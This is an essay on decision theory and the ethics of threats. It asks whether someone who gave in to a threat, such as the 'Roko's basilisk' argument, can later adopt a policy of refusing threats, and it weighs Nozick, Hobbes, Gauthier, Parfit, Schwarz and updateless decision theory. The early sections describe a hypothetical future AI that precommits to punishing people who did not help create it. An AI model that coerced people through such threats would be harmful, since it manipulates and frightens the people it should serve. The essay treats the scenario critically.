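# Refusing threats after having given in to one

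## The question and the ideas it rests on

A policy of refusal is a standing rule to act, whenever someone makes a threat, exactly as one would have acted without it. The usual argument for such a policy is that people make threats because threats work, so a person who never responds to them gives nobody a reason to make one. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms give this argument publicly, and decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, have tried to work out when it is sound. The argument applies most clearly to someone who has never given in. A late refusal is the same policy adopted by someone who has already given in at least once, and its benefit to them is much less clear.

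The question usually comes from someone who has read an argument that a very powerful being may one day punish the people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. Frightened, they give money or months of work to a cause they would otherwise have left alone. Later they read that the right response to such threats is to ignore them, because threateners only bother with people who respond. They find this convincing, but it makes them feel worse, since it seems to put them in the group worth threatening. They want to know whether they can still start ignoring the threat, or whether giving in has ruled that out.

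Fear of this kind is uncommon but real. Raemon, a moderator of the community blog LessWrong, wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that about once a month a new user turns up frightened by some version of the argument, and that explanations rarely satisfy them because there is always an edge case nobody has addressed. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptical site RationalWiki, reproduces a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers in which 142 people (8.8%) said the argument had made them anxious. Another 189 said it had, but that they worry about everything, and 1,275 said it had not. The respondents were self-selected. The question was about anxiety, so the survey doesn't show how many people acted on the fear. A company that has paid to get its files back, or a state that has bought off pirates, faces the same puzzle.

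### What makes something a threat

Most modern work on threats builds on a 1969 essay on coercion by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis. One person coerces another when he aims to keep her from doing something and tells her that, if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to her than not doing it. She must also find the threat credible and refrain, partly to make the consequence less likely.

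An ordinary offer has the same logical form as a threat. In both, one party announces that something will follow if, and only if, the other acts in a certain way. A robber could say "Your money or your life", and so could a pharmaceutical company. To tell threats from offers, we need a baseline, which is how things would have gone for the recipient without the proposal. We then compare that baseline with whichever branch of the proposal the recipient likes less. A passer-by who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, but the robber will harm her if she keeps them, so he is making a threat. A customer who does not pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, and the salesman's proposal leaves her in that same position if she refuses, so he is making an offer.

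Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a statistical baseline (what normally happens) from a moral one (what ought to happen). The choice between them matters in an example of Nozick's. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. Nozick also considered it a threat, but he used the baseline that the slave himself would prefer. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives another objection to the statistical baseline, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a poorer offer.

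For the question of late refusal, the useful baseline is what the other party would have done with no hope of affecting the target's choice. This is a prediction, not a moral judgement. It suits the question because the argument for refusal is about motives, and it works only where the harm has no point apart from its effect on the target. The slave who turns down the task gets the beating he would have got regardless, so a policy of ignoring the owner prevents nothing, however guilty the owner is. The baseline also gives the right result for the merchant, who would keep his goods from a non-payer in any case. Someone asking whether the slave's consent was valid, or whether he deserves blame for what he did under pressure, would have good reason to prefer a moral baseline.

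A threat is a plan to harm someone unless they do as asked, which the threatener would have no reason to carry out except to influence that person's choice. An offer is a plan to make someone better off than the baseline if they do as asked. An employer who tells an idle worker to start working or lose his job is not making a threat in this sense, because the employer has his own reason to stop paying someone who doesn't work. If the worker applies the policy of refusing threats to this warning, he will lose his job.

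Kiener's example of blackmail is harder to classify as a threat or an offer. A man says he will report someone's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. If he would have gone to the police anyway, he is offering to sell his silence. If he cares nothing about the crimes and only wants a participant, he is making a threat. The definition still leaves some cases unclear. A seller who would profit at 15 but refuses to go below 40 is turning down money purely to influence the buyer, which could be a threat or just hard bargaining.

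A negative incentive is a prospect of harm that someone attaches to an option to steer another person away from it. Yielding means doing some or all of what a threat demands because of the threat, not for some other reason. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity; most theorists would say that nobody coerced him. Similarly, someone who gives to a cause after hearing a frightening argument, but would have given to it anyway, has not yielded.

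On Nozick's analysis, the threatener must also communicate with the target. In the opening case, nobody has sent a message, and the supposed threatener does not yet exist. LessWrong writers call this an acausal threat, meaning a supposed threat in which the two sides have no contact and each only reasons about or predicts the other.

### Roko's argument and the advice to ignore it

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko posted an objection to an AI design proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder. The objection later became known as "Roko's basilisk". Yudkowsky had suggested giving a future superintelligent AI the aim of carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

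An AI with that aim would be benevolent, and it would want to exist as early as possible, because people it could have saved die each day it is delayed. Roko argued that it might therefore have precommitted to punish people who knew about the dangers to human survival but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. (A precommitment is a step taken in advance that fixes or constrains a later choice.) The prospect of punishment would push those people to give more now. People who had thought about this argument would be the most likely targets, because they could best anticipate what the AI would do.

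It is not obvious how a punishment could influence a choice made before it. The LessWrong wiki explains the supposed mechanism with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's exact code before he exists, so she knows how he would respond. If she is also certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave the money. The mechanism fails if Bob considers only the effects of his acts. By the time he runs, Alice has already decided, so punishing her would waste resources, and she can see this in his code. Roko therefore needed a Bob who treats his own decision and Alice's prediction of it as linked.

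Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. In the comments he asked for a different design, "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people working to reduce existential risk). Many later retellings present his argument as a pitch for donations, which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote.

But the post did include a cheap way to comply. A worried reader could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer wins and pays in full. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". He appears to have yielded, in a small way, to the threat he had just described.

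Yudkowsky replied within about a day; the anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), dates the reply to 24 July. Much of it was a furious complaint that Roko had published the idea at all. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, which is no help to somebody who already has. He also told them to accept every positive acausal trade, a mutually beneficial exchange between parties who can only predict one another, and to "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He called this an obvious equilibrium, while granting that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his own decision theory. He then deleted the post and banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015. (In 2014 he gave a fuller account of why he thinks the basilisk fails, chiefly that a future AI gains nothing by carrying out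 the punishment.)

RationalWiki's article later put the advice more generally: "the correct strategy to avoid negative incentives is to ignore them." Its reasoning is that people make threats to get results, so threatening someone on whom threats have no effect is pointless. The article extends this to threats against the policy itself. If a threatener announces extra punishment for people who refuse on principle, that is another negative incentive, and the policy is to ignore it too.

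The article also addresses threateners who forecast badly. It argues that if an AI cannot foresee someone's refusal, either its simulation of them is too poor to base a deal on, or it has simulated somebody else, and punishing that simulation does not punish them. This argument helps only against threats that depend on simulation, since a kidnapper who misjudges how a family will respond still has their child. The passage does not discuss readers who have already complied.

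### Choosing an act or choosing a plan

Whether the advice to refuse threats still works for someone who has already given in to one depends partly on a wider dispute in decision theory, usually introduced through Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly presents two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take only that box. It made its prediction and either filled the box or left it empty before the player arrived.

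Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects. The player's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains. So the causal decision theorist takes both, and almost always leaves with $1,000. LessWrong describes causal decision theory as the most popular theory among working decision theorists. The theory's defenders accept that people who take both boxes end up poorer, but they blame the set-up, which rewards people for being disposed to choose badly.

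Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's "timeless" theory, is the view that one should act on the plan that looked best before one's present information came in. Before the predictor made its prediction, the better plan was to take only the opaque box, so the updateless player does that and almost always leaves with the million. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for this plan to look better in advance. If it is right with probability *a* whichever way the player chooses, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*a* on average and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*), so taking one box is worth more once *a* passes 0.5005.

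A threatener who forecasts the target's response before deciding whether to threaten is in much the same position as the being with the boxes, and can likewise be called a predictor. The forecast is made before the threat arrives. The causal decision theorist asks what to do from that point on, while the updateless decision theorist asks which plan for handling threats was best before this one came, and follows it. Both agree that someone who can bind themselves in advance not to give in often should. They disagree about what to do when a threat has arrived and the target never made such a commitment. Someone who adopts refusal late is in that position, with the added difficulty of having already given in.

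### When a threat pays

A numerical example makes the argument for refusal easier to check. Suppose the target loses 10 and the threatener gains 10 if the target meets the demand. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 50 and the threatener loses 5. The threatener also loses 1 by making the threat. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
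| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target yields | −10 | +9 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener inflicts the harm | −50 | −6 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener was bluffing | 0 | −1 |

Let *p* be the threatener's estimate of the chance that the target will yield. A threatener who always follows through expects to gain 10*p*. Against that stand the cost of 1 for making the threat and a cost of 5 in the fraction 1 − *p* of cases where the target refuses. The threat pays if

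10*p* > 1 + 5(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 15*p* > 6, or *p* > 0.4. This is the break-even rate, the chance of yielding above which making a threat pays the threatener. A bluffer never spends the 5, so for a bluffer the condition is just 10*p* > 1, and the break-even rate falls to 0.1.

A threatener who follows through expects to gain 7.5 per threat against someone who yields nine times in ten, but to lose 1.5 against someone who yields three times in ten, and so does better to leave the second person alone. A refuser can deter this threatener without being perfectly steadfast or seeming so, as long as the threatener puts the chance that they will yield below 0.4. A bluffer still expects to gain 2 from someone who yields three times in ten, so a half-convincing refuser will stop attracting serious threats well before they stop attracting empty ones.

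The threatener's calculation does not include the harm of 50. A worse harm helps the threatener only by making the target more likely to yield, so raising it to 5,000 achieves nothing against someone who will refuse whatever the harm is. This is a large part of the policy's appeal in the basilisk case, where the imagined harm is enormous and the fear comes mostly from its size.

Once a threat has arrived, the target loses 10 by yielding. Refusing has an expected loss of 50 times the chance that the threatener follows through, so yielding is better whenever that chance is above one in five. If nothing else is at stake, a causal decision theorist who thinks the threatener is serious will yield.

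An updateless decision theorist compares whole plans. Against a predictor that never errs, someone who plans to yield loses 10 each time a threatener comes along, and someone who plans to refuse loses nothing, because refusers are never threatened. Suppose instead that the predictor misjudges both kinds of target with probability *e*, threatens everyone it takes for a yielder, and always carries out the threat when refused. The refuser then loses 50*e* on average and the yielder 10(1 − *e*), so refusing is the better plan as long as *e* is below one in six. The general case for ignoring threats is therefore fairly robust, but it depends on threateners who can tell refusers from yielders reasonably well and who take their own losses into account.

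It also depends on *p*, which is the threatener's estimate, so a target who privately resolves never to pay again has not changed it. The resolution changes *p* only if the threatener predicts it or sees it in what the target does, and a target who has already paid has given evidence against it (how much that evidence weighs is a matter of reputation). A later policy also can't remove the motive for a threat already made, because the threatener has already spent the 1 on making it and may have collected the 10. A refusal could still affect whether the threatener spends the 5, whether a further demand follows, and whether anyone else tries.

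Showing that refusers do well therefore leaves it open whether a person who has yielded can become one, and at what date the policy starts to count. Four views on this are worth separating:

- Refusal can begin at any time, because the earlier payment is over and the only thing left to choose is how to respond from now on.
- One policy covers the whole life, change of mind included, so a predictor was always dealing with somebody who would yield at first and refuse after hearing the counter-argument.
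- Yielding once makes refusal come too late, because refusal protects only people who had settled on it before the threatener made a forecast.
- A threat known only through an argument never takes hold, so the frightened donor gave in to something that no threatener had a reason to carry out, and can stop without having to win any contest of wills.

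## The view that refusal can begin at any time

The simplest of the four views is that someone who has yielded can start refusing at any time. What they gave up earlier is a sunk cost, meaning one that no present choice can recover, and economists advise people to ignore such costs when making decisions. If a man paid a blackmailer 10 last year, he is 10 poorer today whether or not he pays the next one. In the numerical example, the old payment lowers the target's result by 10 in every row of the table, so it doesn't change which choice is best.

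In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) describes the reasoning behind this view before attacking it. A person who wants her life to go as well as possible can't change how it has gone so far, so she compares her options only by what will follow from them. On this reasoning, each new demand is a new choice, and handing over money in March does not oblige her to hand over more in April.

The old payment can still do harm, because other threateners may hear of it and think the payer is more likely to yield. He is therefore worse off than someone who never paid, but he can still benefit from a policy of refusal. If anything, he has more to gain from it, since he can expect more threats.

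### Binding oneself now

A causal decision theorist cannot change a forecast that a threatener has already made, a difficulty that decision theorists call retro-blackmail. But the forecasts that threateners make next month are partly effects of what she does today, so she has an ordinary causal reason to influence them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), calls the parallel point about Newcomb's problem uncontroversial. A player who knows the game is coming and can commit herself to taking one box before the being makes its prediction should do so. The commitment he has in mind, which he calls binding, turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

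On the earlier numbers, if threateners misjudge one target in twenty, someone who yields loses an average of 9.5 per threatener, and someone who reliably refuses loses 2.5. Binding therefore saves 7 per threatener, so a woman who expects to meet ten of them should be willing to spend up to 70 on it. Her earlier payments don't affect this calculation. If she is going to bind herself at all, she should do it today, because each threatener who makes a forecast while she is still a payer will probably decide to threaten her.

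Schwarz does not think that binding oneself is always wise. He describes a variant, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon works out what each player would do in the original problem and puts the million only in the boxes of those who would have taken both. Players who bound themselves to take one box now lose a million. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition will do better without knowing which kind of demon is more common. The equivalent for threats would be a threatener who seeks out people who refuse on principle and harms them for it. This is a fair warning to someone who has never met a threatener, but a person who has already paid one knows that they have met someone who wanted money and was willing to threaten them for it. A policy of refusal discourages that kind of threatener.

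A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how much a late switch to refusal could achieve in the best conditions. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a person who always carries out his threats, and he regularly threatens to set off a bomb unless the other works for him. The other can escape by becoming a person who ignores threats, because the bomber can see the change and would gain nothing by threatening him. In Parfit's original 1984 version, the worker was already a slave who had yielded many times, and the change still freed him.

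This is possible on the island because the bomber can see what the worker is like now, so he doesn't need to judge him by his record. It is rarely this easy to tell what a real target is like. The bomber also has not already committed to ignoring any change in the worker, as he might have if the two had raced to commit first.

### Whether a payer owes more

Treating the earlier payment as a sunk cost assumes that it created no obligation to pay more. Someone who has given in might think it did, particularly if they told the threatener that more was coming.

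The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), held that promises made under threat are binding. He wrote that covenants, agreements in which one side trusts the other to perform later, "entered into by fear, in the condition of mere nature, are obligatory". By this condition he meant life without a government to enforce agreements. A captive who promises a ransom receives his life in exchange, and since no law forbids the payment, Hobbes considered the contract valid. He concluded that prisoners of war released on trust must pay their ransom, and that a weak prince who accepts a harsh peace out of fear must keep it. Even in a country with laws, he thought, a man who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him.

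Hobbes allowed a new cause of fear to cancel a covenant, but only if it arose after the covenant was made, such as a sign that the other side would not perform. He held that anything that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from keeping the promise. Most late refusers fail this test because they were already afraid of the same thing when they promised. Learning that threateners only bother with people who respond would not help them either, because it is not new evidence about whether the threatener will keep his side.

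Philosophers now usually take the opposite view, that coerced promises do not bind. Eric Chwang defends it in *On Coerced Promises* (2011) with the example of a "mail-in mugger". The mugger's victim has no cash on her, so he makes her promise at gunpoint to post him some the next day. He then leaves the country for good. Chwang includes this detail because if the mugger could come back and shoot her next week, the mugging would still be going on, and calling her agreement a "promise" would add nothing.

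Chwang argues that the victim has no moral reason to post the money. He thinks the point of promising is to let people take on obligations by choice, and the mugger forced this promise on her. He compares the promise to forced consent. If a parent bullies a child into agreeing to an operation, the surgeon may still have good reasons to operate, but the child's agreement isn't one of them. Chwang adds that the mugger would be foolish to rely on the promise, because people who promise at gunpoint give little evidence that they mean to pay.

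An obvious reply is that victims may sometimes want their promises to bind. A mugger who can't rely on a promise might shoot instead, and Hobbes's captive is spared only because the captor believes he will pay. Chwang answers that if some coerced promises were binding, coercers would have a reason to make worse threats to obtain such promises. This applies the argument for refusing threats to promises, and it has the same limitation. A rule that makes captives safer in general may get a particular captive killed.

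*Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (Gilbert 1993) takes a position between these two. Gilbert argues that a forced agreement can still be an agreement. People say "he forced me to agree" without contradicting themselves, and someone who signs with a gun at her head usually knows what she is signing and intends to sign it. For Gilbert, an agreement is a joint decision that commits the parties together, so neither can cancel it alone. She compares it to a lock that needs at least two keys. Each party is obligated for as long as the agreement stands, however it came about.

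But an obligation in Gilbert's sense is only one reason for acting among others. Her example is Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. Ben has an obligation, but the father may still have no moral right to see him honour it and no grounds for complaint if he doesn't. Gilbert thinks the victim should break a coerced agreement if keeping it would bring about something terrible. She also explains that threateners have a reason to force an agreement, because people who feel obliged sometimes do what fear alone would not have made them do. A victim who keeps paying because "I said I would" is reacting as the threatener hoped.

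If someone has promised a threatener more, Hobbes would have them pay unless the law releases them, Gilbert would have them weigh a real but limited obligation against everything else, and Chwang would have them ignore the promise. Chwang's account fits threats best, because it explains why the threatener should gain nothing from forcing the victim to promise. Yet even on Hobbes's view, a man who promised two more instalments owes only those two, and that same afternoon he can adopt a policy of refusing every later demand.

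Someone who promised nothing owes the threatener nothing on any of these views. A private resolution to keep paying is not a promise, and Hobbes held that a covenant binds only if the other party accepts it. He denied that anyone could make a covenant with an animal, or with God except through an intermediary, because the person could not know in either case that the other had accepted. A reader who silently vowed money to a machine that doesn't exist yet has not made a covenant by this standard either.

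Someone who gave in to a threat may owe something to people other than the threatener. Chwang imagines that Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and that Charlie knows nothing about the threat. The promise itself gives Bill no reason to help, but Charlie's innocent reliance on him does. A donor who was frightened into pledging a year's funding to a charity is in a similar position if the charity has hired someone because of the pledge. Out of fairness to the charity, the donor might reasonably give notice or pay for a few more months, and could still refuse every threat from then on.

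### When the next threat comes

The view faces a difficulty because a person who can adopt a policy can also drop it. The reasons for starting today concern a series of future threats, most of which will never come if the policy works. When one does come, the target has to choose between paying and refusing. In the numerical example, she loses 10 if she pays and 50 if she refuses and the threatener follows through. The money she has already spent on becoming a refuser is a sunk cost.

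*Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (Pruss, 2015) illustrates the problem through two characters, John and Patrick. John, who is good at predicting what Patrick will do, blackmails him in a way that guarantees there will be no second demand. Patrick would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses, so it seems he should have adopted a policy of refusing. But once the demand arrives, he does better by dropping the policy. If John can foresee this, the policy does not deter him.

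Some decision theorists reply that Patrick should refuse anyway, and the best-known objection to this comes from Schwarz. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he criticized a paper by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares that he had refereed for a philosophy journal. The paper defended functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Followers of the theory judge an act by asking what would happen if the theory recommended it to everyone who uses the theory, including how this would affect anyone predicting their choices. Schwarz asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it came out, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He thinks that one should obviously pay. The theory's followers refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone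 who is already being blackmailed, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for them.

He adds two conditions. The blackmailer predicts extremely well but not perfectly, so a refuser can end up in this situation. The victim is certain that nothing like it will happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

One commenter objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who refuses, so the refuser could not be ruined. That is correct, but Schwarz had specified that the predictor was imperfect. He accepts that purely selfish people who follow functional decision theory may do better over their lives, but he doesn't accept that as the test of a decision theory. He would rather ask which theory gives better results across many kinds of decision, regardless of how people came to face them. He also admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other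 shares.

The objection damages refusal as a plan less than it seems to, because Schwarz has made the harm so much larger than the demand. In the earlier example, with a demand of 10 and a harm of 50, refusing was the better plan if the predictor made a mistake less than once in six. In general, for a demand *D* and a harm *H*, refusing is the better plan if the error rate is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). If ruin is 100,000 times as bad as losing a dollar, paying becomes the better plan too once the predictor makes more than about one mistake in 100,000. With most blackmailers, then, an updateless decision theorist who uses this rule would pay the dollar, as Schwarz would. They disagree only where the predictor is almost perfect or the harm is closer in size to the demand.

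For a causal decision theorist who has only resolved to refuse, though, Schwarz's point also applies to threats of ordinary size. If she is still free to choose when the next serious threat comes, she will pay the 10. Anyone who thinks refusal can begin at any time needs to explain why it would last beyond the first serious threat.

### Whether a good policy makes each refusal rational

Gauthier argues that people should judge a way of making decisions as a whole, and that an act can be rational because it is part of a good way of deciding. He begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both gain by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida. If he considers only the future consequences of each act, he will have no reason to return his neighbour's help once he has received it. The neighbour knows this and doesn't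 help, so the first farmer harvests alone. He would do better if he could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the help, and then did so.

Gauthier concludes that it is rational to honour a commitment as long as doing so leaves a person better off than if they had made none. The first farmer should therefore help his neighbour, since he is better off sharing the harvest work than harvesting alone, even after giving his own labour in return.

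The rule gives a different result for people who make threats. A threatener whose threat has failed would lose by carrying it out, and would have been better off saying nothing, so Gauthier thinks it would be irrational to do so. This reversed his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He makes an exception for a threatener with a general policy, whose gains from the threats that worked may outweigh the loss from enforcing one that failed. He also remarks, without developing the idea, that the rational response to such threateners may be "a policy of threat resistance".

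His rule extends naturally to refusal. Suppose that without a policy a woman would pay 10 to each of *n* threateners over the coming years, and that with one she meets a single serious threat, which costs her 50. Refusing leaves her better off than having had no policy if 10*n* is more than 50, so the policy must spare her more than five payments. Whatever she paid before adopting it makes no difference, and the rule applies to a late refuser just as it does to anyone else. (Someone who starts at seventy has fewer payments left to save.)

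Gauthier argues, however, that nobody can rationally carry out a threat that would bring on a disaster greater than everything their policy gains them. If the same limit applies to refusal, a woman who faces a harm of 5,000 should refuse only if her policy spares her more than 500 payments. This is sensible advice, but it lets threateners defeat the policy by raising the harm they threaten. The rule is therefore least useful in cases like the basilisk, where the imagined harm has no upper bound.

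Parfit denies that acting on a good disposition is always rational, and he uses the rest of the island story to show why. The worker has become someone who ignores threats. The bomber forgets this and threatens to kill them both unless the worker hands over a coconut. The worker knows that the bomber will do it. Gauthier at first held that refusing was still rational, because the worker had good reason to acquire his disposition. He later narrowed his view, saying that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it has made one's life go better.

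Parfit then changed the story. Ignoring threats once saved the worker's life, but a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. By Gauthier's revised standard he should still refuse, and die, because the disposition has brought him more than he is about to lose by it. Parfit sees no reason to keep a disposition merely because it was once useful. The example is also an objection to the rule in *Assure and Threaten*, which counts benefits already received. It is especially awkward for anyone who holds that refusal can begin at any time. They dismiss the earlier payment as sunk, so it is hard to see why they should treat past savings as a reason to go on refusing.

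Gauthier could instead say that an act is rational only while having the disposition is still in the person's interest. This handles the coconut example. But it allows the worker to abandon his policy as soon as a serious threat makes it bad for him to keep, so it gives no support to refusal when that support is needed.

Parfit himself thinks that people can have good reason to make themselves irrational. He borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and realises that threats no longer work on him. It was rational for the man to take the drug. If he then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he is acting irrationally, even though he was right to put himself in the state that causes him to do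 it.

Gauthier finds it perverse that a rational person should have to find a way around her own rationality. Parfit doesn't think this is an objection, because any form of irrationality could be useful if someone rewarded it. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless their name is Bertie and they are wearing a pink bow tie. That belief would be useful but still false. Similarly, the usefulness of believing that it is rational to ignore threats is no evidence that the belief is true.

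Parfit's argument about the single disastrous act is stronger than Gauthier's. But they agree that a late refuser may have good reason to become someone who ignores threats, which is what matters most to her. They disagree about whether to call her next refusal rational, and this affects how she can become a refuser. Gauthier believes that people cannot sincerely intend to do what they expect to find irrational. If that is true, and Parfit is right about the act, she can't become a refuser just by deciding to. Parfit thinks people can sometimes acquire a disposition they consider irrational to act on, but he concedes that this may take an indirect method such as drugs or hypnosis.

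The philosopher Edward McClennen offered a less drastic method in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he distinguished three ways of handling plans. A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best and abandons it when something else looks better. After a first payment, she resolves to refuse and then pays again. A sophisticated chooser foresees such changes of mind and considers only plans she expects to want to follow at every stage. She expects that she would pay again, so she looks for a way to bind herself. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it because she adopted it, even at points where she would have chosen differently if she were starting afresh. After a first payment, she refuses later threats without needing to bind herself.

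Resolute choice doesn't require drugs or contracts, but it does require that a plan can itself give a person a reason to act. Schwarz would deny this. He thinks a rational player might end up taking one box because she has bound herself to, but could not rationally decide to do so. A late refuser's earlier payment is also some evidence that she isn't resolute. This evidence is weak if she had no plan when she paid, and much stronger if she had already resolved to refuse.

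### Making it cost more to pay

Schwarz and Pruss both suggest ways to make refusal last without settling any of this. They leave causal decision theory as it is and change what the target stands to lose.

In Schwarz's example, Stormy is blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald cares only about his own comfort, he pays. If he is proud enough to prefer exposure for both of them to giving in, refusing is his best choice, and blackmailers who know what he is like will leave him alone. Schwarz says that if he had to design an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow causal decision theory and care about what happens to others. He thinks this would secure most of the benefits that people claim for functional decision theory.

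Pride is hard to acquire on demand, and Pruss's model is closer to something a person could do deliberately. He treats a commitment as a change in one's own payoffs. Promising not to give in makes giving in worse for the person by some amount and changes nothing else. Keeping the promise earns no bonus, because otherwise people would have a reason to promise to do things they would do anyway, such as eating breakfast. Pruss then imagines someone who can lower their own payoffs at will but can never raise them again. They could, for example, build a robot that will give them a painful shock if they pay a blackmailer.

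The numerical example shows how strong the shock has to be. Let *c* be the extra cost that the target has attached to paying. Yielding now costs 10 + *c*, and refusing a threatener who is certain to follow through costs 50. The target will refuse only if

10 + *c* > 50,

which means that *c* must be more than 40. Pride has to close the same gap.

| Self-imposed cost of paying | Total cost of paying | Cost of refusing | What the target does |
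|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | Pays and loses 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | Pays and loses 40 |
| 45 | 55 | 50 | Refuses and loses 50 |

The middle row shows that a penalty too small to prevent payment leaves the target worse off. A target who sets the penalty at 30 still pays the threatener the same 10, but loses four times as much as they would have with no commitment. Someone who has just been frightened into paying may be tempted to swear that they will never forgive themselves if they do it again. Unless that would hurt enough to stop them, the vow only increases their loss the next time they pay.

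A penalty of 45 for giving in works because the target can't remove it. Pruss considers whether they could get around it by making refusal worse, which they can still do. Adding more than 5 to the loss from refusing would lead them to give in. But they would then lose 55 when they could have refused and lost 50, so they have no reason to do it.

The required penalty changes with the threat. If the target thinks the threatener has only an even chance of following through, refusing means an average loss of 25, and the penalty need only be more than 15. At one chance in five or less, no penalty is needed. But if the threatener raises the harm from 50 to 60, a penalty of 45 is too small, and the target ends up paying 10 and suffering the penalty as well. To be safe, the target must therefore set the penalty high enough for the worst credible threat. The target loses nothing to the penalty as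 long as they keep refusing, so they have little reason to keep it moderate. The danger is that someone makes a serious threat anyway, and a very large penalty then holds the target to refusing however bad the harm is, as in Schwarz's case of the dollar and the ruin.

Ordinary people don't have shock robots, and they can usually undo changes to their own payoffs. Heath White, commenting on Pruss's post, pointed out that guilt and other people's disapproval also help deter people from giving in. Guilt is less dependable than disapproval because people forgive themselves. A late refuser has some idea of how much guilt to expect, having already given in once. Penalties that someone else controls are harder to remove. A person could sign a contract to forfeit a large sum if they pay, or give a relative control of their account. A law that punished ransom payments would have a similar effect on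 everyone.

The view is right that having given in before does not stop anyone from refusing, and that a person who promised nothing is free to start refusing today. But against a serious threatener, the decision to refuse will last only if something makes giving in worse than the threatened harm, removes the target's choice, or turns the target into someone who keeps to a plan even when it hurts.

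## The view that one policy covers the whole life, change of mind included

Updateless decision theorists see the payment and the later refusal as parts of one policy. Suppose a woman pays while she is frightened, then reads the argument against paying and refuses from that day on. On this view, she has followed a single policy throughout, which was to pay until she understood why she shouldn't. A good enough predictor would have foreseen both the payments and the refusal before deciding whether to threaten her. Whether her first payments made her worth threatening therefore depends on what a threatener would earn from the whole policy, including her later refusal.

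### A policy as a map from information to acts

A policy in this sense assigns one act to each state of information a person could be in. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions with the highest expected value according to the beliefs the person held before making any of the observations.

Wei Dai introduced the idea in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, by asking readers to imagine being a computer program. The program receives an input, which contains all its memories and everything it currently senses, and returns an output. Anyone who runs a copy of the program on the same input, perhaps to predict what it will do, gets the same output. The program should therefore take all these copies into account when choosing each output.

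Dai later revised the theory, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the revised procedure. The program first calculates the expected value of every possible map from inputs to outputs and picks the map with the highest value. When an input arrives, the program looks up the output that this map gives. Choosing the map doesn't depend on which input arrives, so the program only has to do it once.

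Despite the name, an "updateless" program can learn from what it sees, as Dai's own example of an urn shows. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the program has to state the chance that the ball will be red. The best plan is to give the share of red balls among those left, which starts at 1/2 and falls to 4/9 if the first ball is red. The plan is complete before the first draw, and following it means changing the answer as the balls come out.

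A change of mind about threats can be part of a plan in the same way. The memory of having paid is part of the woman's input, and so is the memory of having read the counter-argument. If we separate only two states of information, before and after reading it, she could have any of four policies: pay in both, refuse in both, pay and then refuse, or refuse and then pay. Refusing in both is the best of these. But before she had heard the case for refusing she was in no position to see that, so the practical comparison for her is between paying in both states and paying only in the first. (Some theorists propose an "open-minded" version of the theory, which lets people revise their plan when they meet an idea they had never considered.)

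### Why nobody threatens a known refuser

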